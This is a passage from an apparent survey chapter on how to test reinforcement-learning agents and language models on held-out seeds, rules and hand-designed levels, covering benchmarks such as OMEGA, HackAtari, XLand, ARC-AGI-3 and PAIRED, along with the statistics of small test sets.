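Researchers now also use generators to train language models. A program writes a puzzle, the model answers in text, and the program checks the answer and assigns the reward. The parameters might be the size of a matrix or the number of letters in a word puzzle. As with mazes, the researcher can test on new seeds, on held-out parameter values, or on types of puzzle absent from training.

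For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of math problems with adjustable complexity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on problems that were harder, combined two skills, or required a different solution method.

The model was trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and tested on the harder level 3. On logic puzzles, where the model began at about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points on the trained levels and 53 points on level 3. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even when training covered levels 1 to 4. This suggests that the model failed more because the problems were too difficult than because they were unfamiliar, but settling the question would require training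 a model on level 5 itself.

In one test of combined skills, the model practised finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and finding roots of polynomials, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training improved accuracy on the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on most combined problems rose by a few points at most, and on the polynomial example it did not rise at all. The two most successful pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. Combined problems require more than an unseen pair of width and density does in a maze, because the model has to work out how the two skills fit together. They may also be harder than either skill alone.

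In the last test, the problems resembled the training problems, but the method the model had practised either didn't work or was far too slow. Accuracy after training was often 0%. Before training, the model scored 70% on one set of problems about the rank of a matrix. Training lowered that score by 30 points while raising accuracy on the familiar type by 56 points. Difficulty can't explain the decline, because the model faced the same kind of test problems before and after training.

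*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 puzzle generators, with separate parameters for difficulty, structure and style. The researchers first compared existing models on easy and hard settings. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 72 points lower on hard code puzzles than on easy ones, and 34 lower on graph puzzles. Stojanovski and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign of shallow competence. But the hard settings are harder for any solver, and the comparison includes no estimate of the best achievable score on them, so the drops alone don't support that interpretation.

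Their training experiments are more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a still smaller model, on one category of puzzles and tested it on others. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
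| Algebra | ARC (visual patterns) | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Several of these gains are larger than those on held-out tasks from the training category, which ranged from 2.0 points for cognition puzzles to 11.7 for algebra. Those tests used only 50 problems, so 2 points is a single problem.

Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that training develops reasoning skills that carry over between domains, but there are other possible explanations. Part of the early rise in reward during training came from learning to format answers properly. The accuracies leave out the formatting reward, but a checker has to find an answer before it can mark it correct, so better formatting may have raised some scores, particularly where the model started near zero. The model had also already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, including algebra, before its reinforcement learning. Practice on algorithms may therefore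 have improved its scores on the new algebra puzzles by making it better at using what it had already learned. A maze agent that starts from random weights has no earlier learning to draw on.

The researchers also trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, and tested them on two established sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error. The only clear gain was on the harder MATH set, where the Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 45.1% to 46.2% on MATH, a difference that could be due to chance.

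Later in the year, *RLVE* (2025) introduced a suite of 400 puzzle environments. Its designers include tasks such as sorting a list, which an ordinary program does far better than a model, because they want the model to learn the underlying reasoning and apply it more broadly. With a suite this large, it is practical to hold out dozens of whole generators at once. The average score over those generators would depend much less on the choice of any one puzzle than the score on a single held-out task would, although puzzles by the same designers may still share features.

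## Testing on rules left out of training

The mazes in the previous section all follow the same rules, whatever their width or density. Walls block the way, and the task is to reach the goal. A researcher can also hold out a rule, so that in the test an object behaves in a new way or something different earns the reward.

In the contextual framework, a new arrangement changes where things are when an episode starts, while a new rule changes how the world responds to the agent's actions or what earns reward. The line between them is not perfectly sharp, because a change in friction also alters how the world responds, and one could describe a rule that is either on or off as a parameter with two values. But a new rule is usually more like a new value of an unordered factor, because it doesn't lie between or beyond the old rules the way a new friction value lies between or beyond the old values.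 Kirk and colleagues expect unordered factors to be the hardest kind to generalize to.

### A key that locks doors

Suppose every level has one door, with the goal behind it. In training, the door is locked until the agent picks up the key. In the test, the door starts unlocked, and picking up the key locks it permanently. Locked and unlocked doors look the same, and touching a locked door ends the episode.

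To succeed in training, the agent must fetch the key before it touches the door. To succeed in the test, it must go to the door and leave the key alone. Until it does one or the other, it sees exactly the same things under both rules, so it makes the choice with the same probabilities. If it fetches the key first in a share u of levels, it succeeds in at most u of them under the training rule and at most 1 − u under the test rule. Therefore

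success rate under the training rule + success rate under the test rule ≤ 1.

An agent that solves 98% of new levels when keys open doors can solve at most 2% of the same levels when keys lock them. Neither a better algorithm nor more training levels can change this.

The agent can beat the bound only if it has other information about the rule. The researcher could state the rule, for example with a symbol on the screen, though the agent must have learned what such symbols mean. Or the agent could discover the rule during the episode. If touching a locked door took only a few timesteps, the agent could try the door first and fetch the key if it didn't open. But an agent that has only seen locked doors has learned that trying them first wastes time, and a policy that receives only the current image cannot remember the result of trying.

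Prior knowledge is a third possibility. A person with no training in the game who sees a key and a closed door will guess that the key opens the door, but in this test that guess is wrong. Prior knowledge helps only if the designer chose rules that agree with it.

When the rule is hidden, the agent must work it out and then act on it to score well. The test is still zero-shot, because the network gets no further training, but it partly measures how well the agent adapts within an episode. Researchers call training for this ability meta-reinforcement learning. A low score is also harder to interpret, because the agent may have explored badly, forgotten what it found, or learned the rule and planned badly.

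### New goals in XLand

Agents in DeepMind's XLand receive the new rule as an input, in the form of a goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in generated 3D worlds with up to three players. In each game, every player has one goal. Goals combine simple conditions from a set of 212, such as holding a purple sphere, seeing the opponent or being near a yellow pyramid. A goal can require several conditions at once or offer up to three alternatives. The agent earns a point for each timestep, out of 900, in which its goal is met. Physics and controls are the same in every game, so XLand holds out rules about what earns reward, but not rules about how objects behave.

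The conditions allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games, and the test set contained 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each played with seven different sets of partners or opponents. The agent earned some reward in 95% of these test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks where it earned nothing and concluded that they were impossible, mostly because the agent had to make another player do something it could not force. A task counts toward the 95% if the agent is rewarded in just one of 900 timesteps, so the figure is evidence of breadth more than skill. To measure skill, they compared the agent with the best score they could get from a mixture of trained agents. Its median result was 112% of that benchmark.

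The training games came from a process similar to the one that made the test games, and any that were too close to the test set were removed. Even if every training game had used just one condition, each condition would have appeared about 3,300 times on average, so the test games were new combinations of very familiar parts. The mix of training games changed as the agent improved, but this only affected how often the agent met each kind of game, not the parts used to build them. The score is good evidence about other games from this process but weak evidence about games built from other conditions.

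The 42 hand-written tasks come closer to a test of out-of-distribution generalization. They include hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and many were either impossible for the training generator to produce or extremely rare in its output. The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900. However, even these tasks use familiar conditions. In hide and seek, for example, the agent had often trained on the seeker's goal of seeing the opponent, though it had never met an opponent whose goal was to stay out of sight.

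In one hand-written task, the agent had to get the other player onto a particular floor. The other player was following the agent, so walking there would have been enough, but the agent could not see the other player's goal and would have had to experiment to discover it. It did not experiment, and it failed. After about half an hour of further training on an easy version of the task, it succeeded consistently. By contrast, when the researchers changed the agent's stated goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training, it did almost as well as with a fixed goal. The agent had learned to pursue new goals when it was given them, but apparently not to experiment to find out how another player would behave.

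### Sampling the rules as well as the levels

In *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a simpler grid-world relative of XLand, the rules and goals are hidden from the agent. A rule changes the world when a condition holds, while a goal only checks whether a condition holds. *XLand-100B* (2024) describes each task as a tree with the goal at its root and rules at the other nodes. *ARM-FM* (2025) quotes one rule, "keys open doors of the same color". Users can combine rules and goals freely, and XLand-MiniGrid comes with millions of unique pre-sampled tasks, so it is easy to train on some tasks and test on others.

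Because the agent has to discover the rules, such a test measures adaptation much more directly than XLand does. But if the same sampler supplies the training and test tasks, the test has the same limitation as testing on unseen seeds, now applied to rule sets instead of levels. The score estimates the agent's average return only over this sampler's rule sets. More training tasks may close the performance gap between old and new rule sets, just as more levels closed it in CoinRun, but they can't add a rule that the sampler lacks. For example, if the sampler has no rule under which a key locks a door, none of its millions of tasks will include one.

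A held-out task may contain no new rules. If a sampler has 50 rules and each task uses three of them, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A training set of 1,000 tasks covers at most about 5% of these, so nearly every test task is a new combination, yet each rule appears in 60 training tasks on average. To hold out a rule, the researcher must remove from training every task that contains it, which is only 6% of the possible sets, and test on those tasks. This takes little extra work, and repeating it for several rules would show whether the result depends on the rule chosen. The held-out rule would be outside the support of the training distribution, although it would have the same format and designers as the others.

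Rule generators still have an advantage over a single game. An agent trained under one rule gains nothing from experimenting to find out which rule applies, but an agent that faces thousands of hidden rule sets has to experiment to earn much reward. Learning to experiment might well help it with a rule outside the generator's list. Held-out tasks from the same generator can't show whether it does, because they only use rules on that list.

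### Atari games made easier

Atari games have no rule generator, so researchers have to alter each game to get a new rule. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 such alterations, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs.

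Most of the alterations are meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder, so if an agent fails, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, as with the easier mazes in the previous section. In Pong, for example, the opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can predict the ball's height from the opponent's position. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that had learned to follow it would play just as well.

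The researchers tested agents that had trained only on the original games. These are typical scores for two kinds of agent, PPO and IMPALA, another standard algorithm:

| Game | Alteration | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent sometimes stands still | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway | Cars stop | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
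| Boxing | Player is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Bowling | Pins moved to the top | 67 | 80 | 45 | 62 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. Stopping the cars makes this trivial, but PPO's score still fell by about three quarters. Unlike the locking key, the stopped cars are visible and require no new strategy, so the agent had the information it needed to cross.

In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Removing the monkeys removes a source of points, so even a perfect player could score lower. But an agent that scores zero is also failing to collect the fruit or reach the joey, although nothing blocks it.

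Not every drop in score comes from a new rule, since the Boxing alteration changes only a colour and another alteration changes the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Testing agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels helps to separate the effects of appearance from those of gameplay. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores sharply, so better vision alone would not have solved the problem.

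To check that the altered games were no harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited well over a hundred people online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for a score and then an altered version, for 15 minutes each. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in a bank-robbing game with extra police cars, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Measured relative to random play, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the same 15 games, and the other pixel-based algorithms did worse than IMPALA.

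The people could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, unlike the agents, whose networks stayed fixed. The people also played the altered version last, after the most practice. Their improvement therefore combines transfer with new learning and doesn't show how well they would have done in their first few seconds. It does support the narrower claim that the altered games are not harder for people.

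The 10 out of 15 is also a poor estimate of how often agents fail after a rule change, because the researchers chose alterations that lowered most agents' scores and that they expected not to lower people's. A wider set of about 30 alterations across 17 games is better evidence. Every type of agent did significantly worse on that set too, although IMPALA's average remained above the human expert level. Each of these agents had trained on a single unaltered game. An agent trained on many versions of Freeway, some with slow cars and some with no cars, might cope easily with stopped cars.

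### Handmade games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of small handmade puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but isn't given instructions or told the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels add mechanics that build on the earlier ones.

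The foundation set up its own game studio and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the studio's other games. One check was whether a single program could solve two of the games in less than half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This is a rare attempt to measure how different two sets of rules are rather than rely on the designer's impression.

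Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The foundation uses the semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the fully private ones for its competition. It deliberately made the private games out of distribution relative to the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics and little overlap. The private games are also much harder, so a drop in scores from public to private games would again reflect both difficulty and unfamiliarity. People can still solve them, since ten members of the public tried each game and the studio kept only those that at least two completed on first contact.

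The foundation chose this split because of a problem it believes its two earlier benchmarks had. Their private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a company could have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. Each private puzzle would still be new, but the training data would include many puzzles close to it. This is the same problem as with held-out levels from the same generator, except that here a model generates the training puzzles.

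Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how few actions the player needs to solve each level. To get the credit for a level, the human number of actions is divided by the player's and the result is squared, with a small bonus for beating the human figure. If a typical person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. A wasteful search for the rules therefore lowers the score even if it succeeds. Later levels count for more, so a player who completes only the first level of a five-level game, using as many actions as a human, earns 1/15 of the maximum, or about 6.7%.

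The designers had a good reason to penalize this. In a 2025 preview with three public and three hidden games, the winning entry completed 18 levels of the hidden games largely by trying as many actions as it could. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the rules allowed up to 96,000 steps for a single game. With that many attempts, an agent can find a solution by chance without understanding much.

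At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. If every game had five levels, a model could get that score by finishing only the first level of about 4 of the 55 games at human speed. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model choose what notes to keep between turns, and it works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using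 features that OpenAI designed for the model.

The games and the model were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference shows how much a model's score on hidden rules can depend on retaining what it has discovered. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much the model reasoned on each turn, while with the Provider Adapter they ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies, and the March scores came from a similarly bare set-up. On that basis, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months.

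Scores on the public games have little bearing on how well a system handles rules left out of its training. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, much as an agent can memorize a fixed Atari level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a self-reported 100% from July 2026 by Tycho, a purpose-built system. In October, *VISTA* (2026) tested a new harness with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, so its results are not comparable with Astra's.

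Even the semi-private games are similar: they all come from one studio, are turn-based, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. ARC Prize acknowledges that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. If the 55 games are treated as random draws from everything the studio might make, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Either Astra score is therefore strong evidence that the model can learn many games of this kind, but not a precise estimate of how many. Neither score measures how well it learns games with random events or no clear end.

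### New to the system and new to its developers

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, distinguished two kinds of novelty in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A situation is new to a system if the system has never encountered it. It is also new to the system's developers if they did not encounter or anticipate it when they built the system. The second condition is stronger, because developers can put their own knowledge into a system without training it on the test.

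Suppose a programmer knows that keys will lock doors in the test and makes the agent try every door before it picks anything up. The agent has never encountered a key that locks doors, but it succeeds because the programmer knew about the rule, so the programmer deserves more credit for the success than the agent does.

An agent's developers have the CoinRun generator and know what its levels contain, even when the seeds are new to the agent. In XLand, the same team built the agent, the training games and the hand-written tests. They also designed part of the network around the fact that goals consist of alternative options, and replacing that part with a simpler design lowered performance by roughly 30% in one experiment. This is a reasonable way to build an agent for XLand, but some of the agent's success with new goals came from what its designers knew about goals in general.

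HackAtari does better by this standard, at least for agents built by other people. Other teams built four of the six kinds of pixel-based agent, presumably without HackAtari's alterations in mind. The remaining two, and the agents that receive descriptions of objects, came from Blüml and colleagues or from their earlier work. They warn that HackAtari could lose this advantage if it becomes popular and people start to design agents for it.

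For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tries to prevent developers from raising scores by preparing for particular games or by preparing for this type of game, for instance by training on imitations or writing suitable strategies into the harness. In *ARC-AGI-3*, an experiment shows how much such preparation can matter. Researchers designed harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tested them on public games those researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

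Broad pretraining makes both kinds of novelty hard to establish. Companies train large models on enormous collections of text and other data, which probably include descriptions, code and discussions of many games. Nobody outside the company can check whether a hidden mechanic resembles something in that data, and the company itself may struggle to tell, because the resemblance need not involve the same words or pictures. Developers' knowledge is no easier to trace. Once a benchmark's format is public, a large company may train on similar material, deliberately or by accident.

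The foundation found signs of this in an earlier test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represented colours as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor which number stood for which colour. But the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about the benchmark. It doesn't show how much that material raised the score, since a model can have learned the colour code and still have to work out each puzzle.

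The same uncertainty applies to Astra. ARC Prize describes the model's notes and its use of actions in detail, but not its training data. The semi-private games have different mechanics from the public ones, so if they have not leaked, simple memorization of the public games cannot explain Astra's score. The score could still reflect either a general ability to discover rules or extensive practice on games of the same style. New games in a different format, made after the model finished training, would test this better.

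A test can reasonably resemble some things the system has already met. The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had never seen it before, but most had probably played other games, and the designers deliberately relied on things everyone knows, such as that objects persist and can collide. A comparison between people and models can allow such knowledge on both sides. But calling a game out of distribution for a particular model requires knowing what that model was trained on. This was easy to know for a CoinRun agent trained on 200 levels, but for the largest models it is currently almost impossible for anyone outside the companies that train them.

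## Testing on levels designed by hand

The handmade games of ARC-AGI-3 have new rules as well as new levels. A researcher can also keep a game's rules the same and test agents on levels designed by hand. These levels don't come from the training generator, so they needn't share properties of its levels, such as the coin's position at the far right in CoinRun.

### Four arcade games

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018. They used four arcade games, each with five human-designed levels. After studying the main components of those levels, they wrote a generator for each game with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Higher settings add enemies and other objects and make the layout more complex.

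The agents trained with A2C and got a new level in every episode. Some trained at full difficulty throughout. Others started at difficulty 0, which rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The researchers trained four agents per setting, with an exception noted below, and tested each for 30 episodes on generated levels and 30 on each human level. The table shows results for whichever kind of training did best on generated levels at full difficulty, as a percentage of the maximum score:

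| Game | Generated levels | Five human levels |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 57% | 0% on all five |
| Solarfox | 63% | 45% to 76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11% to 47% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 10% to 20% |

In Frogs, the player has to cross roads and rivers. The agents won 57% of episodes on the hardest generated levels and none of 600 episodes on the levels designed by hand. Justesen and colleagues considered the two kinds of levels comparable in difficulty, so most of this drop probably comes from the agents' unfamiliarity with the hand-designed levels.

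In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging fire, scores were similar on both kinds of levels. This is the most encouraging result, but it comes from a single trained agent, and another training run might have produced a different result.

The Zelda agents averaged 4.51 points out of a possible 6.87 on generated levels. On the human levels they averaged between 0.88 and 3.74, where the maximum was 8 points on four levels and 10 on the other. They did worst on the fifth human level. Agents trained on only the other four human levels averaged 1.91 there, while agents trained for equally long on generated levels of rising difficulty averaged 0.96. Training on four human levels apparently prepared agents for the fifth better than training on a practically unlimited supply of generated ones, though a comparison on one level is only suggestive.

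To see how the generated levels differed from the human ones, the researchers made a map for each game. They generated 1,000 levels at full difficulty, added the five human levels, and wrote each level as a list of zeros and ones recording which type of object is at which position. Principal component analysis reduced each list to two coordinates that preserve as much of the variation between levels as possible. A clustering algorithm then grouped the levels whose coordinates were close together.

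All five human Boulderdash levels were far from the generated ones, probably because the human levels have a fixed amount of open space, while the generated levels are more varied and look like caves. In Frogs, the most distant human level has a river in the row where the player starts. The generator never makes such a level, so it is outside the generator's support. The other four Frogs levels were near a small cluster of generated levels. In Solarfox and Zelda, the human levels fell within the clusters of generated ones.

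The maps predict the scores only loosely. The agents never won on the four Frogs levels that were near generated ones on the map, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why. The agents also did poorly on Zelda levels that looked quite typical. Two coordinates leave out most of what matters in a level. For example, moving one wall could block the only short route to the key while hardly changing the level's place on the map.

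Justesen and colleagues concluded that success on human-designed levels depends heavily on the design of the generator. This is plausible, but they had only one generator per game, so differences between the games could also explain the results. A more direct test would be to train agents on levels from two generators for the same game and compare their scores on the same human-designed levels.

### Levels built to suit the learner

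When training uses rising difficulty, an agent's results determine which levels it gets next. Environment design extends this idea by choosing or building training levels to suit the agent's current abilities. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the approach and introduced a method called PAIRED.

PAIRED trains three networks together. One builds mazes, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The builder's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, which is the antagonist's best return on a maze minus the protagonist's average return. The antagonist also learns to increase regret, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. An impossible maze earns the builder nothing, because both solvers fail. The builder earns the most from the easiest mazes that only the antagonist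 can solve, because quicker solutions give the antagonist a higher return. As the protagonist improves, the builder must make harder mazes to keep earning reward.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random placement of the walls and with minimax training, which rewards the builder only for making the agent fail. Their hardest tests were three mazes designed by hand, called 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze. They trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts per maze. PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. The minimax agents solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and the agents trained on random levels never solved either.

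Researchers were still using these mazes six years later, although the training methods had changed. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, generate levels at random and keep the ones from which the agent seems to learn most. To score a level, they let the agent play it, calculate how its network would change, and then discard the change. The score is

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α,

where θ stands for the network's weights and α is the size of the training step. If the change follows the gradient, the direction in which the training objective improves fastest, then the change equals α times the gradient. For a small step, the improvement is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change, which equals S. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real training updates don't fully satisfy these assumptions.

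They tested their agents on 12 held-out mazes, including 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, and described the tests as out of distribution. Even agents trained only on random levels solved Labyrinth in 68% of attempts and Maze in 58%, while the corresponding agents in 2020 had scored 0% on both. The two set-ups differ, so the cause of the improvement is unclear, but random levels can evidently prepare an agent for these mazes much better than the 2020 results suggested.

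### Could a random generator produce these mazes?

The builder in Dennis and colleagues' experiments works on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, or 169 in all, surrounded by a border. It places the agent and the goal and then makes 50 attempts to place a wall. An attempt on an occupied cell does nothing, so a level can have at most 50 walls. The number of ways to choose 50 wall cells out of 169 is

169! / (50! · 119!) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴³.

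A hand-made maze with 50 walls is one of these layouts, but the chance that a billion random levels would include it is less than 1 in 10³⁴.

Some hand-made mazes may need more walls than the builder can place. Dividing the grid into 16 rooms takes 45 walls if a doorway joins every pair of neighbouring rooms, which is within the limit. A full maze with one-cell-wide corridors and no loops takes 72, which is over the limit, so the builder could not make Labyrinth or Maze if either is that dense.

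In labeling their tests, Dennis and colleagues mix up which levels are possible in training and which are likely. They also tested agents on a simple four-room layout, which they call within-distribution because its number of walls occurs in training, although they note that random placement is unlikely to produce it. They call another test, 50 Blocks, out of distribution because of its number of walls. But the builder can place 50 walls if no attempt lands on an occupied cell, which would happen in about one random level in 6,500.

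The generator can produce the mazes that fit the limit, but so rarely that the factor w in the bound for mild shifts would be about 10⁴³ or more. Success on random levels therefore guarantees nothing about success on such a maze, and it is reasonable to call these tests out of distribution.

How unfamiliar a maze is to an agent also depends on how much of it the agent sees at once. Dennis and colleagues' agents see only a 5-by-5 patch, so they could do well in a new maze if its patches looked familiar. But even small pieces of a maze are rare in random levels. Away from the border, a straight corridor five cells long and one cell wide, with walls on both sides, appears in about one in 30,000 random levels. Dennis and colleagues attribute PAIRED's success to the fact that patches of the levels it builds look like patches of a maze.

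The same test maze can therefore be much more familiar to an agent trained with PAIRED than to one trained on random levels. A higher score on Labyrinth may mean only that the training levels were more like Labyrinth, so it doesn't show that the agent generalizes further from what it has experienced. Such training levels are still an advantage for anyone who wants an agent that solves mazes, and finding useful training levels is the purpose of environment design.

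### The trouble with a dozen mazes

A test on 12 mazes gives very little information about mazes in general. If the 12 were drawn at random from all the mazes a person might design, Hoeffding's inequality would give an agent's average solve rate a 95% margin of error of 39 percentage points. More attempts at the same 12 mazes would not reduce that margin. Researchers also pick the mazes rather than drawing them at random, so even this wide margin has no firm justification.

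Success can vary greatly between hand-made levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) includes tests on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. On 12 of its test levels, agents trained with a version of ACCEL had an average solve rate of 65%, but their rates on individual levels ranged from 0% to 100%. On the first three levels alone, they averaged 94%. The study used the first 20 levels of an existing collection that fit within a 13-by-13 grid, which limited the room for choosing favourable levels.

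A test can be made larger without a person drawing every level. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained simulated four-legged robots to walk over random terrain. For their held-out tests, they defined seven kinds of structured terrain, such as stairs, trenches and waves, and generated 64 versions of each kind at each of four strengths, for a total of 1,792 levels. Having so many levels makes the score for these seven kinds of terrain much more precise, but the choice of the seven is still subjective.

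Designers' tastes also affect the result, because human levels can share properties just as generated ones do. None of the five human Solarfox levels contains both green and blue gems, while some of the generated ones do. An agent that could handle only one colour at a time might do well on all five human levels, so the generated levels are the more demanding test in this respect.

The hand-made mazes can also influence an agent that never trains on them. Dennis and colleagues chose the settings for their training methods by testing agents on a separate set of levels, which included another maze, another labyrinth and a layout of nine rooms. Keeping these levels out of the final test was good practice, but they were similar in style to the test mazes, so the settings may have suited such mazes better than other unfamiliar levels.

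Reusing the same mazes makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of a method, each of which solves half of all mazes, and reports the one that does best on a set of 12. If the variants' successes are independent, the best one will solve about nine of the 12 on average, so the researcher would report about 76% for a method whose true rate is 50%. Real variants tend to solve the same mazes, which reduces the effect. But if several groups develop methods on the same mazes, the relevant number of variants is the total across all the groups, which nobody counts.

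This may partly explain why agents trained on random levels did so much better on Labyrinth and Maze in 2026 than in 2020, but better implementations could also explain it. Testing on new mazes, made after the researchers finished developing their methods, would help settle the question. If the methods scored much lower on the new mazes than on equally difficult old ones, repeated use of the old mazes would be the likely cause.

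Researchers can avoid some of this by separating the levels that guide training from those that measure the result. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) use an agent's scores on ten mazes to decide which levels it trains on next. They test it on a different set of mazes, randomly generated but the same for every method, and exclude both sets from its training levels. Separating the two sets prevents the training method from adapting to the test mazes, but the researchers could still adapt to them because they see the test scores.

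### Choosing a target before choosing the test

Papers on environment design usually assume that an agent should be able to handle every solvable level a simulator can make. In *DRED*, Garcin and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the levels that matter in a real application are often only a small and highly structured subset of these. On this view, researchers should first decide which distribution of levels they want an agent to handle, then test it on levels from that distribution.

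They illustrate the argument with a grid world in which an agent that sees only the cells next to it has to find a goal. In their target levels, moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to be far from it, so a good policy follows the moss. The simulator could also make levels with the opposite pattern. As with the key that locks doors, no policy can do best on both kinds of level unless it can tell which kind it is in. Training on all solvable levels would therefore teach the agent little about using moss to find the goal.

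Garcin and colleagues started with 512 target levels. Some of the methods they compared used only these levels for training, while others, including ACCEL, generated levels without reference to the target levels. For their own method, they trained a generative network on the 512 levels and used it to make new ones by blending pairs of the originals. They mixed the new levels with the originals and increased the share of new ones during training.

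On 2,048 held-out target levels, their method earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method. It also solved about twice as many of 448 edge cases as the next best method, and about three times as many of 216 levels nine times as large as the training levels. The environment design methods had small generalization gaps but did poorly on both the original 512 levels and the held-out ones, because they had trained on levels that differed too much from the target.

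To detect this problem, Garcin and colleagues propose the shift-induced gap, which is the agent's average return on levels as its training method samples them, minus its average return when every original training level counts equally. A large value means the agent does much better on the levels its method selects than on the ones it is supposed to handle. The ordinary generalization gap can't show this, because an agent may do equally badly on the original and the held-out levels.

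Garcin and colleagues designed the moss-and-lava task to expose this weakness, so the size of their method's advantage may not be typical. Their main argument doesn't depend on this result. Most of their evidence comes from testing on 2,048 held-out levels made by the same generator as the 512 training levels. If that generator represents the levels an agent will face, this is the right test, and success on Labyrinth would be irrelevant.

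Researchers often don't know which levels an agent will face. Dennis and colleagues intended environment design for such cases and acknowledge that it may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test environment. A sample of 512 target levels gives the designer much of that knowledge. Without such a sample, Garcin and colleagues' method has no levels to imitate, and a varied set of hand-made levels may be the best test available. It would still help to explain why those levels resemble the conditions in which someone might use the agent.

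### Scoring the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues proposed an alternative to hand-made mazes in their 2024 paper *No Regrets*. The researcher samples many solvable levels and reports the agent's average success on the fraction where it does worst. The levels have to be solvable because an impossible level would always land in that fraction and lower every agent's score.

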